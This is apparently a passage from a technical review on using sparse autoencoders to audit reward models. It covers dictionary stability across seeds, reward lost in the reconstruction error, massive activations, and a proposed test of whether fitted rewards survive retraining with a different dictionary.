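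For a fitted reward, the last column may matter more than the overlap. A latent that fires in only one run reduces the overlap equally whether it fires weakly or strongly, but a weak one usually contributes less to the score. By the last column's measure, all three modified SAEs were more consistent than TopK on Pythia. With a difference of 0.21, two runs could still produce different scores for individual responses, especially if the reward head gives a large weight to a latent that fires weakly.

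The penalty improved the dictionary's geometry, but this was not enough to make its codes unique. On Pythia, the isometry measure fell from 0.183 for TopK to 0.114 for iSAE, close to the roughly 0.10 expected for 80 random directions in the same 768 dimensions. Yet when Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with a standard sparse-coding algorithm, the overlap between iSAE runs was only 0.47.

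### Atomic features in larger dictionaries

The classical theorems assume that the dictionary has at least as many latents as there are true features. A language model may have far more features than any SAE has latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* addresses this case. It assumes that activations are exact, sparse sums of a fixed set of atomic features, and proves that a dictionary with too few latents still recovers the most common ones. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, with features numbered from most to least common, a good dictionary of $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ when

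$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

for a constant $C$. The sum covers all the features beyond the $m$ most common, so a feature must be common compared with all of them together. The dictionary must also allow the right number of active latents. A rare feature that strongly affects the reward gets no special protection, since the condition depends only on how often features occur.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. In tests on two text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, about 70% of the latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents. The theory also predicts overlap between SAEs trained on different text, and pairs of such SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their latents. These results are more encouraging than the 30% overlap between large Llama dictionaries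 trained with different seeds. But the networks were different, and the size comparison started from a small dictionary, which should contain mostly common features. The test would have to be repeated on a reward network's activations.

The theory also predicts that general latents lost to splitting will return in large enough dictionaries. Recovery of words starting with "a" did get worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest ones. An auditor whose "hedging" latent has split might therefore get it back by allowing more latents to be active.

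Even under the theory's assumptions, a hierarchy leaves some latent weights undetermined. As before, let $p$ stand for hedging and $c$ for whatever distinguishes medical hedging, with activations $z_p$ and $z_c$. For any $\lambda\ge0$,

$$z_p\,p+z_c\,c=(z_p+\lambda z_c)\,p+z_c\,(c-\lambda p)$$

Both latents fire on the same inputs whatever $\lambda$ is, so their labels could stay the same. Suppose again that the reward head is $w=p$. With $\lambda=0$, the medical latent has a weight of 0. With $\lambda=1$, its direction is $(c-p)/\sqrt2$ and its weight is −0.71, which looks like a penalty for medical hedging. On a medical hedge with one unit of each feature, the hedging latent then contributes 2 and the medical latent contributes −1, so the total is still 1. This example fixes which inputs each latent fires on but not the weights, the reverse of Nelson and colleagues' construction.

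### Anchoring latents to the data

A more direct way to make runs agree is to restrict where the latents can point. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Each direction therefore lies in the convex hull of the data, the region the data points enclose. An ordinary SAE can move a latent far from any data point if that slightly improves the reconstruction, and small changes in training can send it somewhere else.

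Averaging over every activation would take too much memory, so they first summarize the data by a smaller set of cluster centers $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

where each row of $W$ holds the weights for one latent, and $\Lambda$ allows a small shift outside the hull. (In this formula, the decoder directions are the rows of $D$.) Without the shift, the constraint makes reconstruction worse. With it, the SAE reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one and remained much more stable.

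Fel and colleagues found an average similarity between seeds of about 0.5 for ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2, while Nelson and colleagues reported 0.836 for the same kind of SAE on a DINOv2 model. The gap shows how much such numbers depend on the details of training. Nelson and colleagues note that both accuracy and stability were very sensitive to the training recipe.

Besides measuring stability, Fel and colleagues ran two tests with known answers, described in their summary of the work, *Archetypal SAEs* (2025). In one, they combined four objects into a single image and checked whether separate latents identified them. In the other, they compared the decoder directions with the directions that an image classifier uses for its classes. The relaxed archetypal SAE did better than ordinary SAEs on both. The classifier test doesn't transfer easily to a reward model, where the only known direction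 is usually the reward head. A dictionary could match that direction with one latent labeled "high reward", but this wouldn't explain the reward.

The constraint can also exclude a true feature. If the activations for hedged responses are $p$ and $p+c$, every average of them contains $p$, so no latent inside the hull can represent $c$ alone, and retraining the SAE does not change this.

### Agreement between runs and recovery of the network's units

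Showing that an SAE is stable is different from showing that its latents are the units the network computes with, but researchers who show the first sometimes assume the second. A procedure that always recovered the network's units would give the same dictionary every time, apart from order and scale, so large disagreements between runs show that the procedure is unreliable. As Nelson and colleagues point out, two different accounts of a network's mechanism can't both be the true one. But the latents that recur may still be genuine, and one run may be closer to the truth than the others.

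Agreement between training runs is much weaker evidence on its own. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, generally gives the same answer when repeated on the same data. But in the tests of the atomic theory, its directions mostly failed to match when the training text changed, with a median overlap of 1% between datasets. Its consistency on one dataset came from the method and the data, and retraining with new seeds wouldn't have revealed this.

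Separately trained SAEs can also all learn the same wrong dictionary. Suppose a network computes with $p$ and $c$, and its activations are always multiples of either $p$ or $p+c$. A researcher trains SAEs with two latents and lets only one fire at a time. The data lie along two lines, so by Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness argument for $k=1$, every SAE that reconstructs perfectly has the same two directions, $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$. This is the absorbed dictionary, and every auditor who relied on it would misdescribe the reward for hedging in the same way.

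Changing the seed can't reveal this mistake, because every run has the same limit of one active latent. If the researcher allows two active latents, the correct dictionary of $p$ and $c$ fits perfectly, but so do the absorbed dictionary and every dictionary between them. Different seeds can then produce different dictionaries, even though the SAE can now learn the correct one.

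## Reward carried by what the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Retraining can't reveal a feature that every run leaves out. SAEs with different seeds may agree on their latents and still omit the same part of the activation, and the reward may depend on that part. If the network has a linear reward head, an auditor can measure the omission directly. Write $\hat h$ for the SAE's reconstruction, including the decoder's bias, so that $h=\hat h+\varepsilon$. Then

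$$R=w^{\top}h+b=w^{\top}\hat h+w^{\top}\varepsilon+b$$

The latents describe $w^{\top}\hat h$ up to a constant, but not $w^{\top}\varepsilon$, whose size depends on both the length and direction of the error.

### Explained variance and lost reward

Explained variance depends on the size of an SAE's reconstruction error but not on its direction. Suppose a network's activations have a total variance of 100, of which 1 lies along the reward direction. An SAE whose reconstruction is constant along that direction and perfect everywhere else would explain 99% of the variance, but the reward computed from its latents would be the same for every response.

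The auditor should instead report the share of the reward's variance that lies in the error:

$$\text{lost share}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(w^{\top}\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(w^{\top}h)}$$

In the example it is 1. For a reward head of length one, explained variance only guarantees that

$$\text{lost share}\le\frac{(1-\text{explained variance})\times\text{total variance}}{\operatorname{Var}(w^{\top}h)}$$

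If the reward direction had 20% of the activation variance, an SAE that explained 99% of the total could lose at most 5% of the variance along that direction. But an average direction in a 4,096-dimensional activation has only 1/4,096 of the variance. To guarantee a loss below 10% along such a direction, the SAE would have to explain more than 99.997% of the total variance.

A small lost share can still change many rankings. If the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction and differences in reward are normally distributed, a lost share of 1% reverses the order of about 3% of pairs, and a lost share of 10% reverses about 10%. But an SAE that shrinks every score by a tenth also has a lost share of 1% and reverses no pairs, so the auditor should report the share of reversed pairs too.

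The auditor should compute both figures from differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the reward has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from differences between prompts, and the error has a variance of 0.1, all of it between responses to the same prompt. The overall lost share is 10%, but the SAE has lost half of the variance that affects which response scores higher.

### Massive activations

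In many language models, most of the variance in activations lies along one direction. Early layers write extremely large values into a few dimensions at a few positions, often the first token, and later layers use them to direct attention. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed how much these massive activations inflate explained variance. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

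Let $s_1$ be that component's share of the variance, and let $U$ stand for the unexplained fraction. Then

$$U_{\text{total}}=s_1\,U_{\text{first}}+(1-s_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed the first component almost exactly, so $U_{\text{rest}}$ was about $U_{\text{total}}/(1-s_1)$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the first component, about 890 times the reported error. That 33% is a variance-weighted average over the remaining directions. A reward direction with little variance could easily lose a larger share, since reconstructing it reduces the squared error less.

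Massive activations also distort lists of important latents. Under a TopK rule, several latents can split the first component among them if the parts of their directions outside that component cancel out. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles, and each seed produces a different set. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the network's predictions had no match in another run.

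Tiles could make a reward look like the sum of large opposing contributions. Suppose the first component is $v$, the reward head is a perpendicular unit vector $u$, and an activation is $100v$. Two tiles pointing along $(v+u)/\sqrt2$ and $(v-u)/\sqrt2$ reconstruct it, each with an activation of 70.7. One adds 50 to the score and the other subtracts 50, although the network's score, apart from its constant, is 0.

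Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the first component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the first component fell by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% for the other models they tested. The subtracted part contributes one exact term to a reward, $(w^{\top}v)(v^{\top}h)$, which doesn't depend on the seed.

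Some reward networks won't need this correction. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first component explained only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents already recurred. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token cut the component's share from 97% to 3%. A reward model like SARM, which reads a Llama-3 model's activation at the end of the text, may therefore avoid most of the problem. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% without the first token.

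Published dictionaries vary just as much. Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the first component was typically 2.1 times the total for the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which cover every layer of five Gemma 3 models. The typical ratio was 98.8 for the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team, 2026), which cover seven models. The Qwen team had removed activations of extreme length from the training data. When Delisle and Tan removed similar outliers, about 0.8% of activations, from their test data, the ratio fell to about 1.03. An auditor therefore needs to know which activations a reported figure includes.

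### What remains in the error

Larger dictionaries reduce the error but may never eliminate it. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves for GPT-4 fitted much better with a constant term, an error that remains however many latents the SAE has. With $k$ active latents, the constant is $e^{-1.32}k^{-0.085}$, so extrapolating to an unlimited dictionary leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. They suggest that the activations may contain structure, or plain noise, that a sparse sum can't capture.

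"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (2024) also reports how the error affects the network. When the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. Yet the same SAE scored 98.2% on the usual scale, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. An auditor who inserts reconstructions into a reward network should therefore compare the change in reward scores with the normal differences between responses, not with the effect of zeroing the activations.

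An SAE's reconstruction error is partly predictable from the original activation. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this using published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations. On another 97,000, the regressions explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself. Large and small SAEs also reconstructed the same tokens poorly, so if a small SAE reconstructs a group of responses badly, a larger one probably will too.

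In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the part of the reconstruction error that linear regression couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. Almost all the improvement came from shrinking the predictable part, which suggests that this part contains most of the features that larger SAEs learn. At other layers the unpredictable part also shrank somewhat, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

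Engels and colleagues tested this interpretation by training a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. A slower, more thorough encoder reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part. Both parts harmed the network's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so an auditor can't dismiss the unpredictable part as harmless noise.

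For a reward, the auditor can run the same regression on the single number $w^{\top}\varepsilon$. If $B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation, and $r$ is the remainder, then

$$w^{\top}\varepsilon=(B^{\top}w)^{\top}h+w^{\top}r$$

apart from a constant. The vector $B^{\top}w$ is a direction along which the SAE consistently loses reward. It has no label, but the auditor can look for kinds of response that score high or low on it. The published percentages can't show how large this part will be, because they average over all directions and the reward head has only one.

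### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

Dorrell's theory of ideal SAEs with an L1 penalty also restricts which features can remain in the error. Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature with direction $u$, which has strength $a$ on a share $p$ of inputs and is absent from the rest. Suppose also that it occurs independently of a latent with direction $d$. With the penalty written as $2\lambda$ times the total activation, Dorrell's condition becomes

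$$-\frac{\lambda}{pa}\;\le\; d^{\top}u\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{(1-p)\,a}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, $a=1$ and $p=0.01$, the latent's cosine similarity to the missing feature can't exceed about 0.10. If it were higher, the SAE could lower its loss by making the latent fire weakly whenever the missing feature appeared. A stronger penalty or a weaker feature raises the limit.

The condition doesn't include the reward head, so a feature that determines the whole reward can stay in the error as easily as an irrelevant one. In a large dictionary, some latent will often have a similarity above 0.10 to any given direction by chance. That latent will then fire for the missing feature, and part of the feature's reward will appear under the latent's label.

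The limits are different for features that depend on each other. As noted earlier, a "dog" latent has to absorb part of a missing "labrador" direction. Dorrell also describes a softer case, in which "yellow" reaches full strength only in daytime scenes but occurs weakly in others. A dictionary can then leave "yellow" in the error unless the "yellow" direction points away from the "daytime" latent's direction.

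A wide enough dictionary could guarantee that little reward is lost. Dorrell shows that adding a latent can't improve the solution once the error on every input has length at most $\lambda$. The lost score is then at most $\lambda\lVert w\rVert$ for any response. But reaching that point may require nearly one latent per input, and a dictionary that large would no longer be a useful description.

The guarantee would also hold only for the SAE's training data. When Dorrell applied SAEs trained on web text to computer code, the clearest violations involved latents that fired on whitespace, which suggests that the SAEs lacked latents for the structure of code. An auditor who uses a web-text SAE on chat responses should therefore measure the lost share on chat responses.

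### Fitting the dictionary to the reward

Two SAEs with the same error and sparsity can preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this with two reconstructions that each get a different coordinate right and distort the other. A reward that depends on the first coordinate would be preserved in one reconstruction but not the other.

Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra penalty for disagreement between two linear models that predict the same target values, one fitted to the original activations and the other to the reconstructions. The penalty reduced the average disagreement by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing the reconstruction error. But on a test of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, GPT-2 did 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points worse with these reconstructions than with those of ordinary SAEs. The penalty allows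 the linear model to be refitted to the reconstructions, whereas GPT-2's own weights stayed fixed during the test. A reward head is also fixed, so preserving what refitted linear models can predict doesn't guarantee that the reward will be preserved.

Beigi and colleagues protect the reward head itself. The SAE in their IR³ method minimizes

$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2^2+\kappa\,(w^{\top}\varepsilon)^2$$

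where the second term is the squared error in the score and $\kappa$ sets its importance. For a reward head of length one, this is the same as stretching the activations by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\kappa}$ along the reward direction and then measuring the ordinary squared error.

In the opening example, $\kappa=99$ would increase the variance of the reward direction from 1 to 100, and the total from 100 to 199. An SAE that explained 99% of that total would leave at most 1.99 units unexplained along the reward direction, or 0.02 in the original units. The extra term would therefore reduce the largest share of the reward direction's variance that the SAE could lose from 100% to 2%. Beigi and colleagues don't report the value of $\kappa$ they used, or how much of the reward remained in the error.

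The term can't show that the latents are the network's own features. An SAE could satisfy it with one latent for high scores and another for low scores, which would reproduce the reward without explaining it. In a less extreme case, which would be harder to notice, the SAE might learn a latent for "polite, well-organized answers" because that combination predicts the score, even if the network represents politeness and organization separately.

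An ordinary SAE learns its latents without information about the reward. If one of them has a large weight, this is some evidence that the reward uses a feature the network already had. If the reward influences which latents the SAE learns, a large weight is partly a result of the training objective. Deshpande notes that researchers have long fitted sparse dictionaries to particular prediction tasks. This is a sensible way to get good predictions, but an auditor also wants the latents to serve as independent evidence.

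A large $\kappa$ might also make the latents less stable. It gives the reward direction much of the variance, as massive activations do for the first principal component. Delisle and Tan found that different seeds divide such a component differently under a TopK rule, which Beigi and colleagues use. The auditor could therefore get an accurate total score but an arbitrary set of latents that add up to it.

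McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a similar aim. They added a loss term that penalizes changes in the language model's predictions when reconstructions replace its activations. An auditor could adapt this for the middle layers of a reward network, where no single direction determines the score, by penalizing changes in the final score. Using the resulting latents as evidence would raise the same problem.

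A safer procedure is to train one SAE without the reward term and a second with it. The first SAE's lost share shows how much of the reward its latents can express without being trained to do so. If the second SAE recovers the rest, the auditor can check whether its important latents also appear in the first. For latents that appear only in the second, the auditor needs separate evidence that the network uses them.

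### Rewards without a reward head

When the auditor fits latent weights directly to a language model's behavior, there is no $w$, and so no $w^{\top}\varepsilon$ to measure. If the dictionary lacks a feature that the reward depends on, the fit assigns some of that feature's weight to latents that tend to occur with it, which is known as omitted-variable bias.

Suppose a model's training rewarded careful reasoning with 2 points and hedging with none. Before training, half of the responses were careful and half were hedged, but the two went together: 80% of careful responses were hedged, compared with 20% of careless ones. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the probability of each careful response by $e^2\approx7.39$, and then everything is rescaled to sum to one:

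| Response | Share before training | Reward | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and hedged | 40% | 2 | 70.5% |
| Careful, not hedged | 10% | 2 | 17.6% |
| Careless and hedged | 10% | 0 | 2.4% |
| Careless, not hedged | 40% | 0 | 9.5% |

Hedging has risen from 50% to 73% of responses, although nothing rewarded it. If the auditor's dictionary has a latent for hedging but none for careful reasoning, the maximum-entropy fit chooses the weight that reproduces this increase:

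$$\hat\theta_{\text{hedging}}=\ln\frac{0.728/0.272}{0.5/0.5}\approx0.99$$

The true weight is 0. If training had instead penalized hedging by 0.5 points, the fitted weight would be 0.49, so the auditor would report a penalty as a reward.

More data would only settle the estimate more firmly on 0.99, and a Bayesian fit would give a narrow range around the same wrong value. The mistake would matter if someone used the fitted reward to train a new model. That model would hedge in 73% of its responses, like the original, so a test that counted hedges would find no difference. But only 64% of its responses would be careful, compared with 88% for the original.

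A dictionary with a latent for careful reasoning would give the correct weights of 2 and 0. The weight on "hedging" therefore depends on which other latents the dictionary contains, even if the hedging latent is identical in both dictionaries.

A reward head lets an auditor detect this bias, though it doesn't prevent it. Suppose a reward network represents hedging and careful reasoning as perpendicular directions, and its reward head responds only to careful reasoning. An SAE with one latent, which fires on hedged responses, gets the lowest squared error by tilting the latent's decoder direction toward careful reasoning. On the pre-training responses, the latent then adds 1.2 points to the score of every hedged response. But the lost share is 64%, so the auditor can tell that something important is missing.

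Without a reward head, the auditor can get a similar warning by comparing the latent-based reward with a more flexible model of the reward. Beigi and colleagues' method already begins by training a reward network on the model's behavior, without a dictionary. The auditor could compare the network's scores with the latent-based reward, again using differences between responses to the same prompt. In the hedging example, if the reward network were accurate, this comparison would show that the hedging latent leaves 65% of the variance in reward unexplained.

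The auditor could also include the reconstruction error in the fit:

$$R(x,\tau)=\theta^{\top}f(x,\tau)+u^{\top}\varepsilon(x,\tau)$$

If the vector of weights $u$ improves predictions on new responses, the error contains something that the reward depends on. In the example, if the activation represents careful reasoning and the dictionary omits it, $u$ can account for the 2 points and the weight on hedging can fall to 0. The error has thousands of dimensions, so fitting $u$ requires much more data or a penalty on $u$, and a strong penalty would push some of the weight back onto hedging. In Liu and colleagues' preference experiments, the whole activation predicted preferences slightly better than the latent activations alone, so the difference can be measurable in practice.

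## Testing whether a fitted reward survives a new dictionary

The lost share measures how much of a reward one dictionary misses. An auditor who wants to know which claims about the reward depend on the dictionary has to refit the reward with other dictionaries and compare the results. None of the studies reviewed here does this in full. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they trained SARM with five dictionary sizes, but they compared only its benchmark scores. Other studies have tried parts of the procedure on different tasks, and their results show what the full test would need to control.

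### The test in steps

The auditor freezes the reward network and trains a set of SAEs on its activations. Four SAEs might differ only in their seed, two in their number of latents and two in how many latents may be active. Each SAE needs its own starting weights, because SAEs that start from the same weights may agree partly for that reason. The auditor chooses the training settings by reconstruction and sparsity, before reading any labels, and sets aside some responses for the final comparison.

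The auditor then refits the reward on each dictionary. If the reward comes from a reward head, the weights are $w^{\top}d_i$. If it is fitted to preferences or behavior, the auditor should choose the penalty on the weights separately for each dictionary, since the same penalty shrinks the weights more in a larger one. Repeating the fit on a single dictionary with resampled data shows how much the weights vary by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin similarly checked the metrics in SAEBench, partly by re-evaluating a fixed SAE with new seeds, and concluded that researchers should not use two of the metrics.

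Each refitted reward then scores the held-out responses, and the auditor compares differences between responses to the same prompt. Some of the responses should be unlike the data used for fitting, such as answers on new topics or answers that a language model wrote to earn a high score. If the network's own score is available, the auditor should compare every refit with it, because two dictionaries can agree with each other and both be wrong. For dictionaries $A$ and $B$,

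$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_A-\hat R_B)=\operatorname{Var}(w^{\top}\varepsilon_A)+\operatorname{Var}(w^{\top}\varepsilon_B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(w^{\top}\varepsilon_A,w^{\top}\varepsilon_B)$$

Suppose the reward has variance 1, each dictionary's error has variance 0.1, and the two errors have correlation 0.9. The difference between the refits then has a variance of only 0.02. The errors are likely to be correlated, because Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

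After comparing scores, the auditor compares reward directions. If the reward was fitted without a reward head, regressing each refit's scores on the activation gives its direction. Suppose careful reasoning and flattery have perpendicular directions of length one, and vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. One refit has the direction $(1,0)$ and another has $(1,1)$, so only the second rewards flattery. Their scores have a correlation of 0.995, but the cosine similarity of their directions is only 0.71. If a new set of responses varies as much in flattery as in careful reasoning, the correlation of the scores also falls to 0.71. Comparing directions can therefore reveal a disagreement before any shifted responses do. With a reward head, $w$ is the same for every dictionary, and the regression shows how well each dictionary preserves it.

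The auditor then matches latents by their encoder and decoder directions and compares their weights. A language model should label each dictionary without access to the others' labels. A good check is whether a label from one dictionary predicts when the matched latent in another fires. The check should include paraphrases of the text, because a latent can recur reliably across dictionaries and still fail to fire on paraphrases. Plain ReLU SAEs had the fewest unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, but in a different comparison, Tian and colleagues found that these SAEs had consistently low sensitivity, and the lowest of any design on Gemma 2 2B.

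The last step is to remove a latent and, separately, its match, and to compare the changes in score on the same responses. If the reward head reads the SAE's layer directly, removing latent $i$ lowers the score by $\omega_i f_i$. The mismatch with latent $j$ in the other dictionary is

$$\frac{\sum_x(\omega_i f_i-\omega'_j f'_j)^2}{\sum_x(\omega_i f_i)^2}=1+q^2-2q\rho,\qquad q=\frac{\omega'_j\lVert f'_j\rVert}{\omega_i\lVert f_i\rVert}$$

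where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations across the responses. If the latents fire in exact proportion but the second contributes half as much, the mismatch is 0.25. If they contribute equally overall but $\rho$ is 0.8, it is 0.40.

Agreement supports a different claim at each level:

| What agrees across dictionaries | What the auditor can say |
|---|---|
| Scores on held-out responses | The refits rank responses of this kind in the same way. |
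| Scores on shifted responses | The agreement extends to the kinds of shift tested. |
| Reward directions | The refits respond to the same changes in the activation. |
| Matched latents, labels and weights | A new dictionary will probably have a "hedging" latent with a similar weight. |
| Effects of removing matched latents | Removing the latent changes the same responses' scores by similar amounts. |

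Only the comparison with the network's own score tests whether the first two claims are also true of the network.

### Tasks where dictionary size did and didn't matter

Some uses of SAEs hardly depend on dictionary size. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to find task-relevant latents that a training set never activated, and had a language model write new examples to activate them. They then trained a detector of toxic requests on the enlarged set. The detector's area under the precision-recall curve was 59.7% with a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 62.6% with 65,536 and 62.7% with 131,072. Allowing 10, 20 or 40 active latents changed it just as little. These differences are smaller than the 4.4-point spread they reported for the default settings.

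They also used the method to train reward models, and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 76.2%, but they varied the dictionary only for toxicity detection. Another of their experiments shows why a stable score isn't evidence of a stable list of latents. They randomly flipped 20% of the judgments about which latents were relevant. The new set of target latents overlapped only 67% with the original, but the detector's score fell by just 2.9 points. If a fitted reward tolerates similar changes, an auditor could replace many of the named latents without noticing a loss of accuracy.

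Dictionary size mattered much more when researchers edited a model through its latents. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) trained four language models on facts about fictional authors, then tried to remove the facts about one author at a time by weakening the latents most specific to that author. They measured selectivity by dividing the increase in the model's loss on that author by the increase on the other authors, so a value of 1 means the loss rose equally on both.

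| Model | Selectivity with about 4,000 latents | Selectivity with about 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

A researcher using the small dictionary would conclude that editing GPT-2 Large's latents harms its knowledge of all the authors about equally, while the large dictionary would make the edit look fairly selective. Some of this difference may come from the size of the edit, since Hatua and colleagues weakened 500 latents in every dictionary, which is 12% of the smallest and under 1% of the largest. An auditor who edits a reward should match the total change in score across dictionaries before comparing side effects.

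### Do matched latents have the same effects?

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested the last step of the procedure on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The study used three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size, with five seeds each. It took 128 latents from each SAE and paired each one with a latent in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per combination. It then removed each latent and its match in turn and compared the changes in the encoder's output on 500 held-out images. A pair passed if its mismatch, calculated as in the formula above but for the whole output, was at most 0.25.

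The pass rate was 12% for one layer of DINOv2, 41% for SigLIP and 70% for a later layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. Only 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 sampled latents, respectively, passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. Similar directions weren't enough to pass, since at the layer with the lowest rate, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7 still failed. The controls show that latents are unlikely to pass by accident. None passed when paired with a latent from an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random, or after the researcher shuffled the matches.

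An auditor could avoid most of the work by comparing contributions at the SAE's own layer, which predicted the result for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. However, those tests used image encoders, and nobody has measured the pass rate for a reward network.

The study also tested replacing a latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other dictionary. This should help if the second dictionary represents the same information with different latents. Of the 544 to 2,048 pairs in each setting that lacked high similarity in both directions, at most 11 passed. Results from the language model Pythia-70M suggest why. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained SAEs with six seeds on two neighboring layers of the model, then calculated attribution graphs, which list how strongly each latent in the first layer affects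 each latent in the second.

Sparse combinations of the first dictionary's directions reproduced 85% of the second dictionary's graph, measured by its squared entries, for the latents active in the second. When the first dictionary's graph kept only its own active latents, the figure fell to 47%. Adding back the tenth of its inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, compared with 11% for a random tenth. So the two dictionaries had largely compatible directions but often selected different latents. Changing only the order of the training data caused nearly as large a drop as changing the seed.

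A TopK cutoff can make two explanations of the same response look more different than they are. Suppose the last latent an SAE keeps has an encoder value of 1.00, and the "hedging" latent has a value of 0.99. Hedging then contributes nothing to the reward. In another dictionary, hedging still has a value of 0.99 but the other latent falls below it, so hedging is kept and contributes 0.99 times its weight. An auditor can recognize such cases by recording the latents just below the cutoff.

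The auditor shouldn't add only those latents to the score, though. In one test, Li predicted how removing a latent would change Pythia's preference for the correct verb form. Accounting for the latents that entered or left the selection made predictions of the SAE's activations much more accurate, but raised the average error in the predicted verb preference from 0.146 to 0.285. The change in reconstruction error cancels part of the latents' apparent effect. For a reward, the auditor needs to track $w^{\top}\varepsilon$ along with the latents' contributions.

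### Measuring every dictionary at the same token

Part of the disagreement between dictionaries can come from the measurement. Researchers often remove a latent at the token where it fires most strongly, and that token varies with the dictionary. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, each with one different training choice, such as a lower learning rate. For Gemma 2 2B, the token with the strongest firing was the same in two SAEs for only 13.9% of latents. Picking at random among the tokens where each latent fired would have given the same token 3.5% of the time.

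Noël then divided the variation in the measured effects into parts. The part that seemed to come from dictionaries disagreeing about particular latents was 7.6% for Gemma 2 2B and 11.9% for Gemma 3 1B. When all six SAEs used the same tokens, it fell to about zero and 2.4%, respectively. A different rule for choosing common tokens gave 6.3% for Gemma 3 1B, so the improvement there is less certain. Using sixteen times as much test text made the problem worse, lowering agreement on the strongest token from 18.1% to 10.0% for Gemma 2 2B.

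These results probably understate how much dictionaries disagree in general, because the SAEs shared their starting weights and the analysis kept only latents that fired at a common token in all six. Those were 55% of the latents tested for one model and 35% for the other. Still, the correction is easy to make and applies directly to rewards. An auditor comparing "hedging" latents from two dictionaries should measure both on the same responses and tokens. If each is measured on the responses where it fires most strongly, one may be tested on medical answers and the other on legal ones.

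Noël also found that dividing an effect by the size of the change to the activation can reverse a comparison. In one case, a trained dictionary's rarest latents had smaller raw effects than a control group but larger effects per unit of change. Researchers should specify which measure they report for a reward, because the raw effect measures how much a latent adds to the score, while the effect per unit measures how strongly the network responds to the latent's direction.

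### A neutrino model and the findings that replicated

A physics study comes closer to the full test than any of these. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) examines PolarBERT, a network that processes light pulses from the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarizes each event as a vector of 256 numbers. A small output network, the direction head, uses this vector to estimate where the neutrino came from. PolarBERT therefore resembles a reward network, with the direction head in place of the reward head.

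They described their results using one dictionary of 1,024 latents, but drew conclusions about the network only from structures that replicated. They repeated the analysis with four seeds, and repeated the search for latents that respond to clean events (those with few of the pulses most prone to noise) across three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity.

A latent similar to the one for bright, clean events appeared with all four seeds and passed every check with three of them. It also had a counterpart in every dictionary in the size and sparsity comparison. The latent for noisy events passed only in the first dictionary, although latents with a similar pattern appeared with the other seeds. Someone who trained only the first dictionary would have reported both latents with equal confidence.

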